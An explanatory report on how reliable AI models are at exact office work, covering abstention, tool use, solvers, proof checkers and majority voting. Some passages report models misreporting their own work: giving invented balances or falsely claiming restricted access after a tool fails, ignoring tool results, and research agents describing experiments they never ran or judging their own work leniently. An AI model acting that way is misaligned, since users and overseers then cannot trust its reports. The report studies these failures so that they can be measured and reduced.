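| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

A single success is much stronger evidence of reliability for the best models than for weaker ones. Even so, GPT-6 Astra passed some but not all of its three attempts about 26% of the time, and failed all three about 25% of the time.

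The harness usually mattered much less than the model. The best and worst harnesses were 8.3 points apart for a typical model, while the best and worst models were 47.9 points apart in a typical harness. Among the five best models, however, the harness mattered slightly more than the model (9.6 points against 7.9), so using only one harness per test is a real limitation of the Princeton study.

The low pass rates partly reflect strict grading. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant and name the files that settled the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220. In 518 attempts, they failed only because they didn't name the right files.

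Other failures would matter more to the clerk. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts failed a requirement not to recommend a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the release of a later month's charges. Across the whole test, 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness requirement still broke a safety requirement, which someone checking only for correctness would have missed.

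GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks and was also one of the models tested. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of individual requirements, but it was sometimes too strict. The graders upheld only 64 of its 80 fails, and only 10 of the 17 on safety. A single wrong fail causes the whole attempt to fail, so the judge's mistakes probably lower the pass rates and make agents look less consistent than they are.

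Koc and colleagues didn't ask agents how confident they were, so their results update the Princeton study's findings on consistency but not on discrimination.

### Why models guess

A model can also express doubt by abstaining, or declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a model that should have abstained. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

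Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling and grammar because their patterns recur, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one it hasn't seen. The researchers prove, under simplified assumptions, that the share of birthdays a pretrained model gets wrong will be at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

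The proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Any model that gives probabilities to statements can also classify them, by accepting those above a certain probability. Suppose it does this for an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of them. The share of errors in the text it generates, $\text{err}$, then satisfies

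$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Here $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate many false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

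Later training is supposed to correct this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better strategy. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

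*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the argument with results from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet it would rank below o4-mini on accuracy.

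One remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p-(1-p)L$ from answering. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point, above 75% if it loses 3, and above 99% if it loses 99. The 99-point penalty would suit a payment that is sent without anyone reviewing it.

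Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. When the scoring was stated, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

In one test, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each question twice and abstained if their own two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell because they sometimes withheld a right answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the method. A user can do the same check by asking a question twice, though it won't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

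### Whether better scoring would be enough

Other researchers accept that scoring encourages guessing but doubt that it is the whole explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some false answers, and that bad incentives only add to them. It also points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. If so, models would learn to sound confident even if every public test penalised errors.

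*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, argues instead that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. They disagree partly because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer, which seems to include "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues count only false statements. The second definition is more useful for the clerk, because a blank is much better than a wrong amount.

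Training seems able to either improve or worsen calibration. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, argues that treating "I don't know" as an error destroys a model's calibration. But the Princeton study found better calibration in recent models, so later training can evidently repair some of the damage.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in current models

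AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in economically useful subjects, scores models in roughly the way Kalai and colleagues recommend. According to Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, the index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

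Scores have risen a lot since then. In a recent ranking by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong, and the other 10% or so were abstentions or other responses counted as neither right nor wrong.

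Gemini 4 Carbon isn't among the top three for accuracy, so it got at most about 66% right. By the same arithmetic, it got at most about 12% wrong, and at least 22% were neither right nor wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right, but it gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share was at most about one third, a difference that a ranking by accuracy wouldn't show.

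These results are for facts recalled from memory and may not apply to reading an invoice. A model may have some sign that it has never seen a fact, but if it misreads £4,817.50 as £4,871.50, the wrong amount is still plausible. On Humanity's First Exam, where most wrong answers came from misread pictures, models rarely declined to answer.

The office can test this on old invoices by telling the model to leave the amount blank when it is unsure. Suppose the model would otherwise get 50 of 1,000 amounts wrong, and it leaves 60 blank. If the blanks include 45 of those 50, the clerk has 60 invoices to read and five wrong amounts remain. If they include only three, she still has 60 invoices to read, but 47 wrong amounts remain.

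## Leaving the exact steps to tools

If a model can't identify which of its totals are wrong, an office can have ordinary software calculate them instead. The model writes a database query or a short program, the software runs it, and the model puts the result into a sentence. Most commercial models can now work this way. How much this helps depends on which steps the mistakes happen in.

### One total, from question to answer

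Suppose the clerk asks for "our sales in March", and the sales table contains four orders:

| Ordered | Invoiced | Before tax | With tax | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 2 March | £1,000 | £1,200 | Paid |
| 9 March | 10 March | £2,500 | £3,000 | Paid |
| 18 March | 20 March | £400 | £480 | Cancelled |
| 30 March | 2 April | £1,500 | £1,800 | Unpaid |

The model has to work out what she means. It might assume that a sale belongs to the month of its invoice, that sales exclude tax and that cancelled orders don't count. It then writes a query in the database language SQL:

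```
SELECT SUM(before_tax) FROM sales
WHERE invoiced BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'
  AND status <> 'Cancelled';
```

The harness sends the query to the database, which finds two matching rows and returns 3500. The model then writes that sales in March were £3,500.

The database would add up four million rows just as reliably. But if the model had used the order date, the total would have been £4,000. Using the column that includes tax would have given £4,200, and forgetting to exclude cancelled orders would have given £3,900. Each of these queries would run without an error and return an exact answer to a slightly different question.

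| Step | Possible error | Does running the query remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | Using order dates when the firm goes by invoice dates | No |
| Writing the query | Misspelling a column's name | Usually, because the database returns an error message |
| Writing the query | Choosing the wrong column or leaving out a condition | No |
| Doing the calculation | Adding wrongly or skipping a row | Yes |
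| Reporting the result | Ignoring it, miscopying it or giving the wrong unit | No |

A model can misreport the units of a result even when its query is correct. If a table stores amounts in pence, the database returns 350000 for sales of £3,500, and the model may report £350,000.

Still, a query is easier to check than a total that the model works out by itself, because somebody can read it. A colleague who knows SQL can see in seconds which date and column the model used. The clerk can also save a query that she has checked and run it again in April with new dates, without using the model.

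### Programs instead of written arithmetic

In 2022, researchers began having models answer word problems by writing a short program, which a computer then ran. These program-aided models still had to understand the problem, but the computer did the arithmetic.

Early models were poor at using tools. *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) describes more than 340 experiments with models such as GPT-3, which had to learn how to call a calculator or a search engine from a few examples in the prompt. Tools barely improved the results, even on difficult calculations, and some methods cost up to ten times as much as using no tools. Jacovi thought that training models to use tools was more promising, and developers now do this routinely.

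Even a model with this training may not use a tool for the part of a job it does badly. *A 50-line python function outperformed every frontier LLM*, from the advertising group WPP, describes a test in which five models followed chains of arbitrary rules. One rule, for example, was to add 354 to any number above 339 and go to rule 3, and otherwise to add up its digits and go to rule 4. Each task had 10 to 100 steps. Models that could look up rules and run Python got 62.7% of the answers right, compared with 52.9% for models without tools. A short Python program was always right and took about a tenth of a second, while the models typically took 25 seconds or more.

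The prompt suggested Python only for "a short, one-line expression", and the models used it for sums as simple as 0 + 1,790. Python did the arithmetic, but the models still had to choose the next rule and carry the number forward at every step. If the average task had 55 steps, all equally hard, a 62.7% success rate would mean about 99.2% accuracy per step. A model that wrote the whole procedure as one program would have to get it right only once, but the prompt steered the models away from that.

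WPP's figures are also weaker evidence than they look. The program's perfect score means little, because WPP apparently used the same code to work out the right answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better without tools, scoring 86.7%. WPP doesn't give the number of trials, but the scores for individual models are consistent with about 15 trials each. With so few trials, the ten-point gap could be due to chance.

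A simple set of file and code tools didn't help in DELEGATE-52 either. GPT models damaged documents slightly more with the tools than without them. Tools help most when a program can do all the steps that must be exact, as the database does for the sales total.

### Skipped calls and ignored results

A tool can't help if the model doesn't call it, or calls it and then ignores the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, measured how often each happens. In 750 tasks from fields such as finance, medicine and law, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that differed from what the model might remember, such as an unexpected share price. Another 250 tasks came with the same tools but didn't need them.

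| Model | Used the tool properly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |

The last column covers the 250 tasks that needed no tool. In the rest of the failures, the model called the tool but added invented details to its result.

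Grok 4.3 had the best score of the 19 models. Needless calls were rare except in the two Llama 3.1 models, which are old. The most common failure by far was not calling a tool that the task required. When the 17 models other than Llama 3.1 did call the tool, they used the result properly 91% to 99% of the time, even though Soni had chosen values to encourage answers from memory. An office can therefore avoid most of these failures by having the harness require a call for every question about the office's own records. The tested models are older than the current ones, which may skip fewer calls.

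Sometimes a tool call succeeds but returns nothing useful. In SQL, for example, a sum over no matching rows returns an empty value called NULL, which a model might report as sales of zero. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied such cases with 1,024 questions about fictional records, including bank balances and stock levels. They forced the model to call a tool that never returned a usable answer. In one example, the balance came back as "#Zx!!". It would be honest to reply that the value was unreadable, and dishonest to give a balance such as $4,182.30 or to claim that the model isn't allowed to see balances.

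Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model in the study, gave dishonest replies to 14.1% of the 688 questions used for the main results. It never did so when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but blacked out the value, the rate was 45.3%. Most of the dishonest replies therefore came from cases where the model had to notice the problem itself.

The researchers then told the model to begin each reply with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, which cut dishonest replies to 0.87%. The line is also easy for a program to read, so a harness can stop a failed lookup from reaching a customer. However, the experiment used only unusable tool results, so it doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good one. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, though three other models showed a similar pattern.

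*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), a broader test of seven models, disturbed each stage of tool use in turn, from the user's request to the tool's output. Changes to the output did the most harm. An office that builds its own tools can prevent some of this harm by having them return a clear error when a result is empty, cut off or out of date.

### A valid format can hold a wrong answer

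Other software often has to read what a model writes. An accounting program might expect JSON, a standard text format with named fields such as "customer" and "amount". A missing bracket can make the whole reply unreadable to the program.

Developers can prevent this with constrained decoding, which limits the tokens that the model can produce at each step. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Before the software picks a token, it removes every token that would break the rules and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p_i$ is the original probability of token $i$, its new probability is

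$$p_i'=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in A}p_j}.$$

According to an article republished by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, most model providers offer this for JSON, but the same method could enforce other formats or even restrict a model to legal chess moves. Output that follows the rules can still be wrong. A legal chess move can lose the game, and a model can write £4,871.50, a valid amount, when the invoice is for £4,817.50.

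A strict format can even cause errors. Suppose an invoice is badly smudged, and the model gives a 90% probability to writing "unreadable", 6% to £4,817.50 and 4% to £4,871.50. If the format accepts only a number, the software removes "unreadable", and the probabilities of the two amounts rise to 60% and 40%. The accounts program receives a normal-looking figure, with no sign that the model would probably have written "unreadable". The developer can avoid this by allowing the field to be blank.

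The O'Reilly article also warns that forcing a model to write JSON may make its answers worse. One way to avoid this is to let the model reason freely first and require JSON only for the final answer.

### Handing the reasoning to a logic solver

Some exact tasks, such as drawing up a staff rota or deciding which customers owe a late fee, involve many interacting rules. A model can translate these rules into a logical language and have a program called a solver find an answer that satisfies them all.

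Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested this with answer set programming (ASP), a language that handles exceptions well. A rule for late fees could look like this:

$$\text{late\_fee}(X)\leftarrow \text{overdue}(X),\ \text{not disputed}(X).$$

It means that invoice $X$ incurs a late fee if it is overdue, unless there is evidence that the customer has disputed it. If someone later records a dispute, the solver no longer concludes that the fee applies.

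Five models from 2025 or earlier worked on 1,000 problems, including logic puzzles, unusual sudokus, planning tasks and rules with exceptions. They got an average of 51.3% right when they answered directly, and 54.6% when they wrote a logic program that a solver ran once. The average rose to 78.0% when they could also read the solver's output and revise the program. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts, because the 54.6% average is based on only one program per problem.

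The solver helped most on problems that required a long search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the largest logic puzzles by itself and all of them with the solver, and it wrote about the same amount of text with or without it. The solver did not improve overall results on a set of board-game questions that stated which rule took priority.

The remaining errors show the difference between a valid program and a correct one. The table shows the number of failures by the four reasoning models on three sets of puzzles.

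| Problem with the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax, so it couldn't run | 360 | 18 |
| Ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Found no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Found a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Revision removed nearly all the syntax errors, because the solver reports them. But the number of programs that ran normally and gave a wrong solution rose slightly, probably because some programs had deeper mistakes that appeared only once they could run. These silent errors made up 19% of all failures before revision and 49% afterwards.

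The solver couldn't catch these errors because it only works out what follows from the program. The model itself decided whether the program matched the problem, and 5% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved were wrong, as were 37% of those that DeepSeek V3 approved.

The choice of solver also matters. Ishay and Lee repeated the experiment with SMT, a type of solver that is harder to use for rules with exceptions. On the hardest logic puzzles, models did better with SMT than with ASP when they had no reference guide to either language. But on one test of reasoning with exceptions, models using SMT got only 35.8% right, barely better than guessing, compared with 59.0% without a solver.

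### Pairing a generator with a verifier

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who also worked on the graph-colouring experiment, has proposed a general design for such systems. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model should suggest answers and sound external verifiers should decide which to accept.

In their design, the model proposes a plan and "critics" examine it. Hard critics are programs that check requirements with definite answers, such as whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics, which can be models, judge matters such as style. If any hard critic rejects the plan, the system prompts the model again, with or without a list of the errors. The system accepts a plan only when all the hard critics approve it, so its guarantee comes from them.

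In this design, an expert sets up the rules that the critics apply, once for each kind of problem, and the user clarifies what they want. The model can help with both tasks. But Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the cycle of retries, partly to save time and partly because a person who prompts the model repeatedly can give away the answer. They call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioner.

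When the paper came out, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. With a checking program and up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking puzzles and 70% of delivery problems. When the researchers disguised the block puzzles by renaming the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%, even with the checker. A sound checker can reject every bad plan, but the system still fails if the model never proposes a good one.

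The claim in the paper's title holds up poorly against later results. In the 2024 results, no model solved more than 4.3% of the disguised block puzzles on its own. In Ishay and Lee's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 83.7% of a sample of such puzzles without a solver and 98.3% with one. There is still good reason to use the design, because at 83.7% about one plan in six fails and someone has to find out which ones.

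Kambhampati and colleagues also accept that a conventional solver can be far more efficient than their system when it can handle the problem directly. The clerk doesn't need a model to propose March totals and a program to check them when a database can add them up correctly. Their design is more useful for work like scheduling deliveries, where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

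This pairing is strongest in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and a short list of basic assumptions, the axioms.

Without a checker, a model that got each step right 99.9% of the time would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing a 10,000-step proof with no errors, if errors in different steps were independent. Lean checks each step, so the model can find out which one failed, repair it and continue, and a reader doesn't have to trust the model.

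In 2026, AI systems used such checkers on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company's models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) mentions earlier mathematical results from OpenAI whose proofs others could check independently. Taylor, who runs an AI company, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is growing much more slowly than their abilities.

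Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. For example, Lean has a type for whole numbers from zero upwards, in which subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a firm asks a model to prove that its software never lets a customer's balance fall below zero. If the model uses this type for the balance, the proof takes one line and Lean accepts it. But the theorem follows from the type alone, so it would hold even if the software went wrong whenever a customer overpaid.

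Changing one condition can change what a proof establishes. For example, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, as the mathematician Terence Tao described on his blog, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that this can happen with no outside force. Both proofs are correct, but a reader can't use a proof checker to determine which one answers the question they had in mind.

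Reading the statement, including every definition it relies on, is usually much less work than reading the proof. Someone also has to check that the proof uses no extra assumptions, which is easy because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

The same problem affects checks of everyday work. *Grading the Graders* (2026) catalogues failures in systems that verify a model's reasoning, and traces all of them to the verifier's input rather than the verifier itself. In one case, the verifier had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model gave it the wrong subproblems to check. In others, it never received the final answer, or it checked a condition the model had made up. A payroll checker could fail the same way if it confirmed each person's basic pay and overtime but never received the total the firm paid out.

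### Verifiable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its much weaker performance on open-ended ones. This gives reason to doubt that models are at their best in broad work, such as planning and coming up with ideas, as people who want to leave exact steps to tools often assume.

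This is to be expected if verifiers matter as much as the results in logic and mathematics suggest. When a program can check the answer, a system can discard wrong answers and try again, and developers can use the same check to reward correct answers in training. Neither is easy to do with a business plan or a research proposal.

Kapoor and colleagues base their view partly on a test of whether AI can do research by itself. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* article, describes the test. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. The scientists who wrote the original papers then graded its work.

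The agent did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a reasonable review of earlier research and caught its own fabrications. But the scientists gave its papers scores of only 2 and 1 out of 6. It settled on an idea too early, rarely went back when a method failed and judged its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing power unused.

Two papers are a very small sample, and scientists may harshly judge a different approach to their own question. Some researchers also thought a harness with stricter controls would have fixed some of the problems.

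A larger test had a similar result. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 papers following up on unpublished ideas from scientists at American national laboratories. Each scientist listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet, and none of the 135 papers met them all. That is a strict standard, but 114 papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

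Those contradictory numbers are errors in the exact steps of an open-ended job, and tools could prevent many of them. A program could copy each result from the agent's records into the paper, just as it could fill in the amount on the clerk's letter, but it couldn't make the research question worthwhile.

Models also produce less varied ideas than their fluent writing might suggest, although this is changing. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (James Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had developed from the scientists' own papers. Models without reasoning kept producing similar ideas, while reasoning models explored a wider range. No model spontaneously suggested that an effect might not exist, which human researchers do more readily. Other models' ratings of the ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, so a second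 model is a poor verifier for this kind of work.

There is also evidence that the newest models are good at some open-ended tasks. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing a study for a given question is still open-ended, but the question narrows down what a good design looks like.

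All these tests are about original research, which is far harder than most office writing. A letter about an overdue invoice doesn't need a new idea, and the clerk can judge it in less than a minute. The results are more relevant if she asks for a plan to reduce late payments. The model will probably write a sensible, well-organised plan, but no program can check whether it addresses the real reason customers pay late.

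Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep doing the essential work between those tasks that is hard to formalise. In the sales total example, people would decide whether a sale counts from its order date or its invoice date.

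## Splitting tasks and voting to remove errors

A program can't do some exact steps because they depend on reading. Suppose the clerk has 1,000 receipts to sort into the firm's expense categories. Each receipt has one right category, but no database query can find it, and nobody has a list of the right answers. She could still have the model sort each receipt several times and keep the most common answer.

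If the model is right 95% of the time on every receipt and its errors are independent, the chance that at least two votes out of three are right is

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=0.95^3+3\times0.95^2\times0.05\approx 99.3\%.$$

The expected number of wrong receipts falls from 50 to about seven with three votes, and to about one with five. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result for juries in the 18th century. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows, but it approaches zero if each juror is more likely to be wrong.

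In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues applied voting to language models in a method they called self-consistency. They sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, by 17.9 percentage points because wrong solutions make errors in different places.

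Voting can also improve accuracy very little. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, took up to 30 answers per question from 13 small open models, most of which had to answer before explaining. On GSM8K, the chance that at least one answer was right rose from 34.3% to 54.4%, but the most common answer was hardly more accurate than a single one. More votes only make the winner more likely to be the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right.

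### One call for every move

MAKER, the system that solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves, uses voting at every step of a long task (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

With 20 discs, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER makes a separate request to the model for each one. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disc. Under this strategy, the model moves the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disc, and otherwise makes the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which the software puts into the next prompt. A history of mistakes reduced accuracy in the running-total experiment, but that can't happen here because the prompt doesn't include the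 history of replies.

The software then discards any reply that is malformed or too long (over 750 tokens in the main run), without checking whether the move is right. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misidentified which discs it could move and kept contradicting itself until it reached its length limit. Meyerson and colleagues first tried repairing malformed replies, but discarding them worked better, mainly because it reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

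MAKER keeps sampling answers to each step until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If $k$ is 3, voting stops at 3–0 but continues at 3–1.

### Why a small lead is enough

Let $p$ be the chance that a vote is right, and assume the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Every sequence of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, that the wrong answer wins. The winner always finishes exactly $k$ votes ahead, so the first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the vote gives the right answer is therefore

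$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At 99% accuracy, raising $k$ by one divides the error rate by about 99. Over a million steps, this gives:

| Lead required ($k$) | Average votes per step | Wrong steps expected | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 102 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.01 | 99% |

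Raising $k$ from 3 to 4 takes a third more computation, and the system goes from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding. With $k=5$, it could do 100 million steps with the same 99% chance of success. Voting lets the system handle longer tasks with only a few more votes per step, instead of a more accurate model.

Cutting the task into single steps keeps voting affordable, because two replies that each cover many steps agree only if every step matches. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that a model with 99% accuracy per step would cost about 2.7 times as much to run in blocks of 100 steps as in single steps, and about 150 times as much in blocks of 500.

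### The million-move run

Before the full run, the researchers estimated several models' error rates on random steps and calculated the lead in votes each model would need for a 95% chance of a run without errors.

| Model | Wrong steps | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
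| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, partly because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B. At the model's measured error rate, a single attempt at each move would have produced about 2,300 mistakes. By requiring a lead of three votes, they got all 1,048,575 moves right. The $3,500 figure is the cost they projected from the trial, not the final bill.

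The vote was close on a few steps, and one step took 18 votes to decide. The model sometimes read a list of discs from the wrong end and proposed putting disc 13 on a peg whose top disc was 2. Some of these replies put disc 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so they counted as different answers and the votes for the wrong move were divided.

### One hard step can spoil the run

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard. Suppose that a million steps are practically perfect but the model gets one other step right only 60% of the time. With $k=3$, the vote on that step is right 77% of the time, so the chance of a perfect run can't be higher than that. Raising $k$ to 10 raises the limit to 98%.

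If the model gets that step right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting lowers the chance of the right answer to 23% with $k=3$ and to less than 2% with $k=10$. This would happen with the invoice on which a model gives the subtotal more often than the amount due. For voting to work, the right answer only has to be the most likely one, but this must be true at every step.

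The Tower of Hanoi comes close to meeting this condition. GPT-4.1-mini was expected to make about 22 errors in each of two runs on the same 10,000 sample steps, and it got no step wrong in both runs. Other puzzles are further from meeting it. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested Checkers Jumping, where red and blue pieces in a single row have to swap sides. The table below shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini finished without an error at sizes that take fewer than 200 moves.

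| Method | 143 moves | 168 moves | 195 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate call for each move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a required lead of three votes | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

The model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. When it erred, it had usually chosen the right move but miscopied the board, leaving out one red piece from a long row of identical ones. It tended to make the same mistake each time, so extra votes confirmed the wrong answer. The next call received only the faulty board, with nothing to indicate that a piece was missing. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

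Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when its answers disagree. The system first collects several answers for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, it prompts the model to write out eight moves in a row, starting once from the current position and once from the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and takes votes from the rest until one answer leads by three.

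Starting earlier can greatly improve accuracy. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of one puzzle right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

LEAD prevents errors better than it repairs them. Once it has accepted a wrong move, it discards any sequence that conflicts with that move. It also accepts a wrong answer immediately if all the first votes agree on it. On the longest puzzle for GPT-5.2, unanimous wrong votes were so common that the researchers had to raise the number of first votes to 70. LEAD also uses more tokens than ordinary voting. At 195 moves, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

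A fix that takes less computation might be to number the pieces, so that the model no longer has to copy a row of identical symbols. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but didn't test it.

### Votes from different models

Different models had trouble with largely different moves in Checkers Jumping, so a vote among them might correct their individual errors. Errors that models share are harder to outvote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but voting couldn't identify which model was right.

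This pattern also appears outside law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice dataset, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

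A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If the average correlation between voters' errors is $\rho$, then $N$ votes are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 votes are worth fewer than two.

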